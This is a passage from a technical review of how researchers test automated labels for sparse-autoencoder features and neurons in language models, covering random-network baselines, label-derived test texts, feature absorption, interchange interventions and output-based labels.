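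Nobody knows what the model's real features are, so these results can't show whether the fully trained SAEs had found them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some features are far more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

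The SAEs mostly recovered the most common features. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct most of the data without finding the other features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one. The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

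### Tests that do tell the networks apart

Some measures do separate trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether an SAE's features reappear after retraining from a different random start. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth in at most 5%.

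With a randomly initialised GPT-2, the same procedure produced a much smaller share of stable features, although detection scores could still be high. The drop is somewhat surprising if random networks preserve single tokens, because the same token features should then appear in every run. Each run may have covered a different selection of tokens, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 features.

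Stability was also related to what the labels describe. In the trained model, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%. GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable from the label alone in 88 of 100 cases. Unstable features may still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that those from different runs lie in much the same region of the activation space, which each SAE seems to divide up differently.

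*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar contrast for features made from a model's own dimensions, without an SAE. Average scores, where 0.5 is chance, were 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random ones. A search without given concepts found only one candidate in the random models, and it fired on unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input vectors that pass through the random layers.

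Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, where SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suspect language is different because many of its concepts, like its words, are rare. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once isn't necessarily rare.

### Which claims survive

A high average label score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned concepts, even if the score is well above chance, because random Pythia models had similar averages. The right comparison is with the score of a random network. Average scores are also less reliable for comparing SAEs, since a method could raise its average by producing more single-token features.

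This result doesn't show that any particular label is wrong. The label "the token 'Monday'" can be true of a feature in a trained or a random network. Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE on a random network arguably faithfully describes what the network does, which is simply to pass on its input. They also don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks, and their entropy results suggest that SAEs do learn more.

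A researcher can test whether a feature's label predicts its activations better than a short list of tokens does. If the rule "fires on 'Stark'" predicts them as well as a label about authority does, the label gives no reason to think that the model learned a concept. If the feature fires on many different words and its label predicts the activations better than any short list, a random network is much less likely to produce the same result.

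For a whole SAE, the researcher can repeat the labelling on a randomised copy of the model and compare features with similar entropy. A copy that keeps the trained embeddings shows what the later layers add, while a fully randomised copy shows what training adds as a whole. A perfect SAE's score is also a useful reference. On artificial data, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with randomised ones and with an ideal one that contains the true features. A useful test should score the ideal SAE highest and the ordinary SAEs clearly above the randomised ones.

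## Testing a label on text written for the purpose

Researchers can compare an SAE with one for a random network to get a reference point for its labels as a group, but they learn little about any single label this way. To test whether a label is too broad, they need text that fits the label and was chosen without regard to whether the feature fires on it. Random corpus text seldom has anything to do with the label, so a test on held-out text usually includes very little that fits. Hard negatives expose broad labels, but researchers choose them because the feature doesn't fire on them, so they can't be used to measure how often it fires on text that fits. The most direct solution is to write text to fit the label.

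### What five random texts miss

Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's simulation score for such a label would come from ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The five strongest all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error can only show up if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share p of all texts in the corpus does, the chance of this is

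1 − (1 − p)^5

If a small fraction p of texts contain "2001", the chance that five random texts include at least one of them is about 5p. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance is 0.5%, so the label could get a perfect score in 199 out of 200 tests. A researcher would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance of including a single "2001". But if the researcher writes texts from the label and half of them contain "2001", five texts are enough for a 97% chance.

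Oikarinen and colleagues tested this weakness more generally. They took correct descriptions of a unit and made them too narrow, by deleting half the examples marked as fitting, or too broad, by marking extra ones. A useful measure should give the altered description a lower score. Only five of 18 measures passed both tests. Correlation passed both, but failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top and random examples, as OpenAI had done.

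### An audit of 300 labels

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL on sentences generated to fit them. They chose 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence around each one. The label's precision was the share of these sentences in which the neuron fired on the word or phrase.

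To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 which ones fitted the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and removed the invalid and ambiguous ones. For labels about spelling they used a program, because GPT-3.5 doesn't have direct access to the letters in a token.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. In other words, the neurons did not fire on about a third of the text that fitted their labels, and half of the text that did activate them fitted no part of the label. Labels about the form of words did better than the rest on precision, at 0.78 compared with 0.62. The researchers combined the two measures into an F1 score, which is high only if both are:

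F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 was 0.56. When they paired neurons with labels at random, it was 0.00, so the labels did contain real information.

F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. This is partly because all 300 labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range. Still, the simulation score did not help find the better labels among them.

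The recall figure is somewhat harsh, because any activation above zero, however weak, counted as firing. The same rule made high precision easier to achieve. Huang and colleagues also tested labels by intervening on the neurons, and the results were even less encouraging.

Text written to test the labels showed that a neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired consistently on names like "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". The days it missed did not have "on" in front of them. The neuron seems to respond partly to a grammatical pattern that days of the week often appear in. If this is the neuron described earlier, the pattern can't be the whole explanation, because that neuron also fired on "every Wednesday evening".

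Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". The neuron's activations were about as high for large changes as for small ones, so a label about the size of a change would have been better. They inspected 100 labels with recall errors, and at least six involved opposites in this way. Most of the others involved text that was unrelated to the label but had its own theme.

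Puri and colleagues later turned this kind of test into a standard score, which they call clarity. They have a language model write texts from the label, then compare the feature's activations on those texts with its activations on random natural text. Clarity is |2 × AUROC − 1|, so it runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for complete separation. They use natural text for the comparison, rather than asking the model for texts without the concept, because telling it to avoid a subject could influence what it writes. Clarity is a good way to find mistaken labels, such as "belt" for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt", but it can't show whether the feature also fires on similar concepts, because the comparison is again with random text.

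### Writing similar text without a label

When text written to match a label doesn't activate the feature, either the label is inaccurate or it describes the concept well but the feature misses some examples of it. Tian and colleagues (September 2025) did not use labels, so that they could measure these missed examples separately.

The test started with 15 activating excerpts for each feature, taken from 2 million tokens of text. Ten were the excerpts with the strongest activations, and the other five were sampled so that stronger activations were more likely to be chosen. Each excerpt had the activating token in the middle and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1 mini was given these excerpts with the activating tokens marked, and it wrote ten new texts that kept what the excerpts had in common and varied in the same ways. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", a new text might be about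 a watermelon-eating competition. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

In early experiments, adding an automated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues attribute this to labels that were too general or imprecise. If they are right, the labels misled the writer even though it also had the evidence.

Their main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, the 82 mentioned earlier (6%) fired on at most half of their new texts. Twenty-three of the 82 fired on at most a fifth of their texts, and eight fired on none.

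Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but chance can't easily explain this result. If every feature fired on 90% of similar texts, only about two of the 1,347 would fire on five or fewer out of ten. This calculation treats the ten texts as independent, although they come from a single reply and could share a flaw. For example, three of the eight features with zero sensitivity may have failed to fire because the new texts began with the words meant to activate them. In general, texts with few words before the target failed more often.

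The new texts were also slightly less varied than real ones. Of the pairs of new texts for the same feature, 27.9% shared a sequence of at least two tokens, compared with 18.0% of pairs of real excerpts.

People compared 102 texts with activating excerpts, without knowing where each text came from, to check that the new texts that had failed to activate the feature really were similar to the excerpts. They rated 79% of these 62 new texts as "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of real activating texts as "indistinguishable", and gave all the texts written for other features one of the two lowest ratings.

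This is good evidence that the generated texts were reasonable, but GPT-4.1 mini and the raters could both have missed a narrower pattern. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a reader who overlooks the negation would see no difference between "we had to stop" and the excerpts. The feature would then get a low score for not firing on "stop" in general, even though it only responds to the negated uses.

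Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity. Across SAEs for the same layer of Gemma, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The trend remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire. It also appeared in a second collection, which includes seven types of SAE in sizes up to 65,000 features. At a given width, SAEs that allow more features to be active at once had higher sensitivity.

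These averages describe only the easier features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that had fewer than 15 activating excerpts, or that fired on fewer than 90% of its excerpts after they were shortened. The second rule removed 51% of the remaining features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. It prevents failures caused by missing context from counting against a feature, but it also removes many features that depend on longer passages. The trend was the same with other cut-offs.

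### Why a feature skips some words

Feature absorption is one known cause of such gaps. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied it using the first letters of words. In an SAE with 16,000 features for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to respond to words that start with S, and it detects them with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

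The SAE still encodes that "short" starts with S. The decoder column of feature 1085 contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the column of feature 6510. But on "short", feature 1085 is about five times as active as feature 6510 typically is, so it adds about as much of that direction to the reconstruction as feature 6510 typically does. Chanin and colleagues say that feature 1085 has absorbed the more general feature.

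SAE training encourages this because it penalises activity. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, and that the model's activation for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE has two ways to rebuild it exactly:

- **Two features fire.** One adds the S direction and the other adds the "short" direction, each with an activation of 1. The penalty is 2λ.
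- **One feature fires.** Its decoder column points along the sum of the two directions, which has length √2. If the penalty takes column length into account, it is about 1.41λ.

The second solution gives a lower training loss each time the word occurs. To keep the S feature inactive, training only has to subtract the "short" direction from the feature's encoder row, so that the two parts of the match cancel. The feature still fires on other words that start with S.

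Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which they knew the true features. They used four directions, one active 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the four were independent, a small SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then made the second direction active only when the first was, just as "short" can't occur without a word that starts with S. After this change, the SAE feature for the first direction did not activate when the second was active, so it missed a fifth of the cases where it should have activated.

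Top contexts can't reveal absorption because they contain only text on which the feature fires. A list for feature 6510 could include thousands of words that start with S, all consistent with the label, and never include "short". The label might have perfect recall and still be imprecise, because it also covers "short", on which the feature doesn't fire.

Text written to test a label can also miss cases where the label is wrong. If a feature doesn't activate on 5% of the words that start with S and a researcher tests 20 of them at random, there is a 36% chance that all 20 activate it. Even if one failed, the researcher could easily dismiss it as noise. Labels about first letters can be tested more thoroughly, because a program can check every word in the model's vocabulary.

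Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those that allow fewer features to be active at once. Tian and colleagues found low sensitivity under the same conditions, so absorption may account for some of their results, though they did not test this. The measured rates of absorption are probably too low, because they leave out cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the general feature still fires weakly.

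The word "absorption" now has more than one meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, mainly use it for an SAE that represents a whole family, such as apples, bananas and pears, with one shared direction for fruit. In their model, each member of the family consists of the shared direction plus its own direction of length α. If k members are present, separate features rebuild the activation exactly at a cost of λk, where λ is the price of each active feature. One shared feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The shared feature is cheaper if

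λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The kind of absorption Zhang and colleagues describe can make a label too narrow, as when a feature labelled "apples" fires on all fruit, while the kind Chanin and colleagues describe can make a label too broad, as when a feature labelled "fruit" skips apples.

### Finding the concept in real text

Written texts contain only what their writer thinks of. Real text is more varied, but a researcher needs a way to find the concept in it without using the feature. Bricken and colleagues did this for their Arabic-script feature in 2023 by having a program score each string s:

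log( P(s | Arabic) / P(s) )

The score is positive if s is more likely in Arabic text than in the corpus as a whole. By Bayes' rule, it equals log(P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)), which is easier to calculate. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts Arabic letters in their own blocks. The program sets P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in s is in one of these blocks, and to one in ten billion otherwise. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. If P(Arabic) is set to that share, a fully Arabic string scores about 6.6 and any other string about −16.

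Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activations had a correlation of 0.74 with this score after the researchers applied a threshold at zero. Both Arabic text that the feature misses and other text on which it fires lower the correlation.

Some of the misses appear only when one counts individual tokens. Arabic characters often take up two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first. These misses don't matter for telling whether a passage contains Arabic, although they look like a serious gap in a token count.

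The program can also be wrong. For a feature that fires on DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues modelled DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G. The feature also fired on sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters, which the program failed to match. A researcher who didn't read these examples would have counted them as errors in the feature.

A program like this can't recognise most concepts. In a July 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Jermyn and Batson used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. For each of the four features that Templeton and colleagues had examined most closely, the model rated 160,000 snippets from 0 to 10 for relevance to the feature's concept. The researchers then counted how often the feature fired anywhere in the relevant snippets.

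The bridge feature was too rare to test, even though the snippets contained about 20 million tokens. The other three, for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, mostly did not fire on snippets about their concepts. For example, the brain-science feature did not fire on a passage Claude had rated 10, about proteins that prevent nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, and the tourist-attraction feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

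These are some of the best-known SAE features, and Claude had judged that their labels fit most of the text they fire on. Other features often fired in the gaps. Turner, Jermyn and Batson found one that tends to fire close to the word "brain", often where the brain-science feature does not. They conclude that several features may together represent a broad topic, but they couldn't explain all the gaps this way.

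Their method catches cases that written tests miss, but it needs very many ratings and still fails for rare concepts. For most labels, it makes sense to write the main test and add whatever real examples a keyword search finds.

### A procedure for testing a label

Before writing any text, the researcher should make the label precise enough that two people would agree on what fits it. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues ask whether that label covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza or both. They also find it unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. The researcher should also decide how strong an activation has to be to count, and whether it can occur anywhere in the text or only on a certain word.

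The test needs three kinds of text, and the table gives examples for the label "days of the week". The numbers in the table are a reasonable starting point rather than an established standard.

| Kind of text | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Positives across the concept | All seven days, with and without "on", in news, fiction, emails and timetables | 70, ten for each day |
| Near misses | "March", "the weekend", "daily", and Friday as the name of a character in *Robinson Crusoe* | 50 |
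| Pairs with the same meaning | "The shop shuts on Monday" and "Monday is when the shop shuts" | 20 pairs |
| Pairs with one important change | "I saw it on Monday" and "I saw it on Facebook" | 20 pairs |

The positives measure precision and should cover every part of the concept. If the label names a short list, the researcher can test every item. For a broader label such as "fruit", it helps to list the main types first and to include members common enough to have features of their own, since absorption is most likely for those members. A label meant for several languages needs positives in each, because features that fire on an English sentence often don't fire on its Serbian translation.

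The results for each category of test examples matter more than the average. Suppose a test has ten positive examples for each day of the week, and a feature fires on all of them except those for Thursday. It fires on 60 of the 70 positives, an average of 0.86. The zero out of ten for Thursday shows a specific gap, which could be mistaken for a little noise from the average alone.

Near misses, which are texts that almost contain the labelled concept, show whether the label is too narrow. If the feature also fires on "March" and "the weekend", a label about dates and times may be better. Language models are not good at writing near misses, so a person should check them. Near misses can't measure recall, because nobody can think of everything else that might activate a feature. Measuring recall still requires a random sample of the texts on which the feature fires.

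Pairs of texts that differ in one respect help to identify what the feature responds to. If its activation changes when only the wording does, it may be responding to a particular phrase. If its activation stays the same when the meaning changes, as when "drastic" replaces "negligible", the label probably includes a condition that the feature doesn't depend on. If a change had no systematic effect, it would lower the activation in about ten of 20 pairs, and in 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

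Whoever writes the positives should see the label but not the activating contexts. Otherwise the writer may copy a pattern that the label doesn't mention, and the label will seem better than it is. The texts should have at least a sentence or so before the word meant to activate the feature, because Tian and colleagues saw failures with short openings.

Many published tests are smaller than this. Huang and colleagues used 20 phrases per label, and Puri and colleagues say that generated test sets usually contain 5 to 20 texts. With 20 positives, a measured precision of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.18, compared with 0.09 for 70 positives. A feature that fires on all 20 could still miss up to 14% of the concept. Delisle and Tan used up to 50 examples of each kind in their prediction tests, which is closer to the number required for a careful check.

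Beyond this size, varying the texts probably helps more than adding to them. Some evidence for this comes from a related task, training a simple classifier on a model's activations. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), classifiers for high-stakes situations reached an average AUROC of 0.744 with 10 texts written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.868 with 80 and 0.900 with 590. But for some kinds of conflict between instructions, classifiers trained on 80 texts scored 0.16 to 0.18 lower than those trained on 590. A small set apparently covers some concepts well but leaves out important parts of others.

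A researcher who revises the label because of the test needs to test the new label on new texts. A label rewritten to exclude "Facebook" will pass a test that contains "Facebook", but it may still be wrong about a word that nobody has tried.

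## Testing a label by changing the feature

Even a label that predicts every firing of a feature doesn't show how the model uses the feature. A feature that fires only on days of the week might help the model compute which day comes next, or the model might not use it at all.

Researchers test a label by intervening on the feature while the model runs. Setting the activation to zero shows whether the model's output on a particular text depends on the feature. Amplifying it shows what the feature can make the model write. Replacing it with the activation from another text shows whether the feature carries a specific piece of information, such as which day it is.

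### Swapping activations between two inputs

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL with the third method, known as an interchange intervention. They explain it with prompts of the form "The year after Y is" and a neuron labelled "years":

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. The model answers 2001.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
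3. Read the answer. If the neuron tells later layers which year the prompt contains, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

In symbols, the label passes if

τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s))

for every pair of inputs. Here s is the prompt that supplies the activation z, b is the prompt that receives it, M is the state of the whole model, a is the neuron and τ reads the answer from that state. The score is the share of pairs for which the equation holds.

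Swapping a neuron's value is more informative than setting it to zero. Zeroing a neuron could spoil an answer for many reasons, but it is unlikely to change 2024 to 2001 by accident. The swapped-in value is also one the neuron takes in practice. The model has to solve the task perfectly before the test, because otherwise it might have given a wrong answer even without the swap.

The year task only illustrates the method. For the test, Huang and colleagues chose six concepts that cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels, and two tasks for each concept. The table gives one task per concept.

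| Labels about | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" | "3.2" |
| Verbs | "They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also" | "played" |
| Locations | "The capital of Canada is" | "Ottawa" |
| Names of people | "Alice didn't come because" | "she" |
| Time expressions | "Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is" | "Thursday" |
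| Plurals | "We saw the trees, which" | "were" |

One experiment ran 256 random pairs of prompts per task and swapped groups of neurons, starting with the 1% of a layer's neurons whose labels for the concept scored highest. For comparison, it also swapped equally large groups of random neurons, and groups whose activations best separated the concept's words from the other words in the test prompts.

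On most tasks, editing the neurons with the best-scoring labels worked no better than editing random ones. Labels about numbers were the only exception, and even the neurons chosen by these labels did far worse than those chosen by their activations.

The second comparison group succeeded even though its neurons were also chosen only by watching when they fired, so activations can be a good guide to what a model uses. The fault was in the labels, which is less surprising given the errors in precision and recall that Huang and colleagues had already found in them.

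No single neuron changed the model's answer on any task, but single neurons may still contribute to the answer. Suppose 100 neurons each add one point to the answer 2024. Swapping one of them gives 99 points to 2024 and one to 2001. The answer stays the same, so the test counts as a failure even though the neuron did what its label predicts. Measuring the change in the probability of each answer would detect this small contribution.

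GPT-2 XL does seem to spread its information in this way. Swapping all the neurons of the first layer had a strong effect, and the 20% that best matched the concept accounted for 80% of that effect. In the middle and later layers, Huang and colleagues had to swap several consecutive layers together to see an effect. Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

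Huang and colleagues also regard a single successful task as strong evidence for a label, while each failure only reduces confidence in it. A failure is weaker evidence because two neurons labelled "numbers" might do different jobs, one detecting a number in the first layer and the other comparing two numbers in a later layer. A neuron that fails at unit conversion could still pass a test of comparison.

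### Intervention scoring

Interchange interventions require someone to design a task that depends on the labelled concept. Paulo and colleagues wanted a test that works for any feature. They had found features that are hard to describe by their contexts but easy to describe by their effects, such as one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation. This feature fires where such a word is likely to come next. "The scandal badly damaged the company's" and "She was widely known for her" could both be such contexts, but they have little else in common. An explainer given only the contexts has to infer what the model is about to write, while one given the effect only has to recognize that the words in a list are similar.

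Intervention scoring measures how much easier it is to guess the label after reading text that the model wrote with the feature amplified:

S = E_x [ E_{i∼G_I(x)} log p(z | i) − E_{g∼G(x)} log p(z | g) ]

In this formula, z is the label, x is a prompt, and E is an average. G(x) denotes the model's ordinary continuations of the prompt, and G_I(x) its continuations under the intervention. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, assigns the label a probability p after each kind of text. If the label "reputation" has a probability of 0.02 after a continuation generated with the feature amplified and 0.005 after an ordinary one, the log probabilities differ by log 4, or about 1.39. Surprisal scoring does the reverse and measures how probable a text is given the label.

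For each feature, Paulo and colleagues sampled 40 passages in which it fires, across all levels of activation strength, and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fires. They gave ten of these prompts to the explainer, together with the next tokens whose probability rose most under the intervention. For scoring, the model continued each of the other 30 once normally and once with the feature amplified, for up to eight tokens. The scorer then judged how well the label completed a sentence saying that the passage contains "an amplified amount of" something.

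### Why the strength has to be fixed

A strong enough intervention makes almost any direction look meaningful. If researchers push a random direction until the model writes "fish" after every prompt, the label "fish" will get an excellent score. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same strength, which they define by the effect on the model's predictions:

σ = E_x [ D_KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_I(· | x) ) ]

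D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the next-token probabilities without the intervention, p, to those with it, p_I. Suppose the model gives two words a probability of 50% each. An intervention that changes these to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02, and one that changes them to 90% and 10% gives 0.51.

To compare features fairly, Paulo and colleagues searched for the amount of amplification that brought each one to within about 10% of the chosen divergence. They did not set every feature to the same activation, because an activation of 50 might hardly affect the output for one feature and overwhelm it for another.

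At equal strength, SAE features scored higher than features of an SAE with random weights. Their labels also scored higher than labels taken from other features, so the score depends on the label. SAE features in later layers scored higher, probably because they are closer to the output. Random features remained hard to interpret even in later layers.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose contexts were hard to describe tended to have effects that were a little easier to describe. Fuzzing tested labels written from contexts, while intervention scoring tested labels written from promoted tokens, so the correlation doesn't mean that an accurate label for the contexts is a worse guide to the effect. The pattern also wasn't general, because the correlation was small in early layers, where all intervention scores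 were low, and in the last layer tested.

Changing the feature helps keep features from being discarded because of a low fuzzing score. A low score can mean that the feature has no simple meaning, but it can also mean that the explainer looked at what activates the feature when it should have looked at the feature's effect on the output. The test also misses some effects, since eight tokens are too few to show a change in the structure of an argument or the plot of a story.

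### Labels written from promoted words

If some features are best described by their output, explainers should have evidence about the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared labels written from contexts with labels written from two kinds of word list.

The first list, shown on Neuronpedia's pages, ranks words by how strongly the feature promotes them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to label the feature from the 50 highest and 50 lowest words. For the second list, they ran the model on 32 short prompts, ran it again with the feature's activation fixed at a high value, and collected the words whose scores changed most on average. This takes slightly more computation but includes the feature's effects through later layers.

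They then tested the labels in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't. A label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model containing the feature continued three open prompts, such as "I think", with the feature amplified to four strengths. It did the same for two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini received the label and the three sets of text and had to pick the set produced by amplifying the labelled feature, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

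The residual stream is the state that each layer reads and adds to. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, labels from contexts led to the right choice in the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for labels from the first word list and 54.9% for labels from the second. Allowing for lucky guesses, the context labels were informative in about a quarter of cases and the labels from the first list in about a third.

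Labels from contexts usually did better in the input test, but sometimes only slightly. For the same Gemma features, a label based on both word lists passed 53.1% of the time, 3.5 percentage points less than a label from contexts. The gap was wider for neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where labels from contexts passed 85.6% of the time and labels from the two word lists passed 71.2% and 74% of the time. Word lists take much less work to produce, because nobody has to search a corpus.

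The best labels used both kinds of evidence. For the Gemma features, adding either word list to the contexts raised the pass rate on the input test to about 67%, roughly ten points higher than with contexts alone, so evidence about the output also helped to describe the input. On the output test, the best combinations were right about 66% of the time, which corresponds to the labels being informative in about half of the cases. Labels written from all the evidence at once tended to do better on the input test, while writing separate labels and simply joining them worked best on the output test. Having a language model merge the separate labels made the results worse.

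Both tests are fairly easy to pass. The label "the word 'stop'" would pass the input test for a feature that fires only after "don't", as long as one of the five sentences contained "don't stop". The output test has the same weakness as detection with random negatives. A broad label such as "technology" would be enough to pick out the right text if the other two features were about cooking and football. The test would be harder if the other two features had directions similar to that of the feature being labelled.

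Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the two kinds of label side by side for 100 Gemma features, considering only labels that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the context label and the word-list label | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The word list gives a more general concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

In one of their examples, a feature fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. A label based on contexts would be "competition between companies", and one based on promoted words would be "war". Only the combination explains that the feature helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who amplified the feature based on the context label alone might be surprised to get text about battles.

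Promoted words can also help find text that activates a feature when a corpus search has missed it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia lists as dead because they never fired. For each feature, they tried 150 sentences written from the output labels and 1,450 sequences made of words from the lists. At least one of these inputs worked for 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the other part of the layer they tested. In 73% of the successful cases, the sequence contained only the start marker and a single token.

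That is good evidence that a corpus can make a working feature look dead, but weaker evidence about the labels. With 1,600 attempts, researchers may succeed by luck. Models also often behave unusually at the very beginning of a text, so a feature that fires on a lone word after the start marker may not fire on that word in a sentence.

Word lists contain only the model's own tokens, so they are of little use for describing a feature that tracks position in a text. The first method also works poorly in early layers, because much of the model still lies between the feature and the output.

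### How unrelated contexts can share one effect

Contexts can mislead an explainer even when a neuron does something simple. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author, but its automated label leaves out the name. Someone reading its contexts would find computer security and the New Testament, and would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

The explanation lies in the way a neuron is built. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as adding its activation multiplied by one fixed vector:

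h′ = h + a · w

The activation a depends on the context, but the vector w is always the same. In a much simplified example, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two numbers, the first high in text about password crackers and the second high in text about the Gospels. The unrelated inputs (4, 0) and (0, 4) both give an activation of 4, so the neuron adds 4w in both cases. If w promotes "John", one neuron can help the model recall two facts that happen to have the same answer.

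The number of patterns in the contexts that activate a neuron is a poor measure of how many things the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges and colleagues take a similar view and describe neurons first by their function in the network, and only then by what the activating texts have in common.

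The "John" neuron can also mislead explainers because its activation is negative when it adds "John". In models like Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two matches with its input. One match acts as a gate, which must be open for the neuron to have much effect. The other can be negative, and this neuron's gate opens only when it is, so the neuron adds "John" by adding −w. An explainer who collected the texts with the highest positive activations would miss the texts where this happens. SAE features with ReLU don't have this problem, because they are never negative.

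Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what a neuron adds. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the lens as a way to find out which concepts a model is representing partway through its layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number in one layer changes each number in a later layer. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, so it can include the effects of later layers, which Neuronpedia's word lists leave out. But the average may be wrong for a particular text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some positions add a lot of noise to it. Switching the neuron off in that text is a more direct test.

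An output label isn't enough on its own either. "Adds 'John'" leaves out that the neuron fires on text about password crackers, so it would be a poor description for someone who wanted to use the neuron to flag such text.

### Choosing a feature to steer

People who steer a model usually search for a label and amplify the feature that has it, assuming that a feature with a good label will also be useful for steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025) tested this assumption by ranking 90 SAEs for three language models by the quality of their labels and by how well their features steered the model. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of about 0.3. Ignoring ties, this means that the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With only the features that had the largest effect on the model's next-token predictions,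 the correlation disappeared or became slightly negative.

The comparison suggests that label scores are a weak criterion for choosing which features to steer. Measuring each candidate feature's effect on a few prompts is more relevant and takes little work. Because the comparison is between whole SAEs, it doesn't measure how often a particular label misleads someone.

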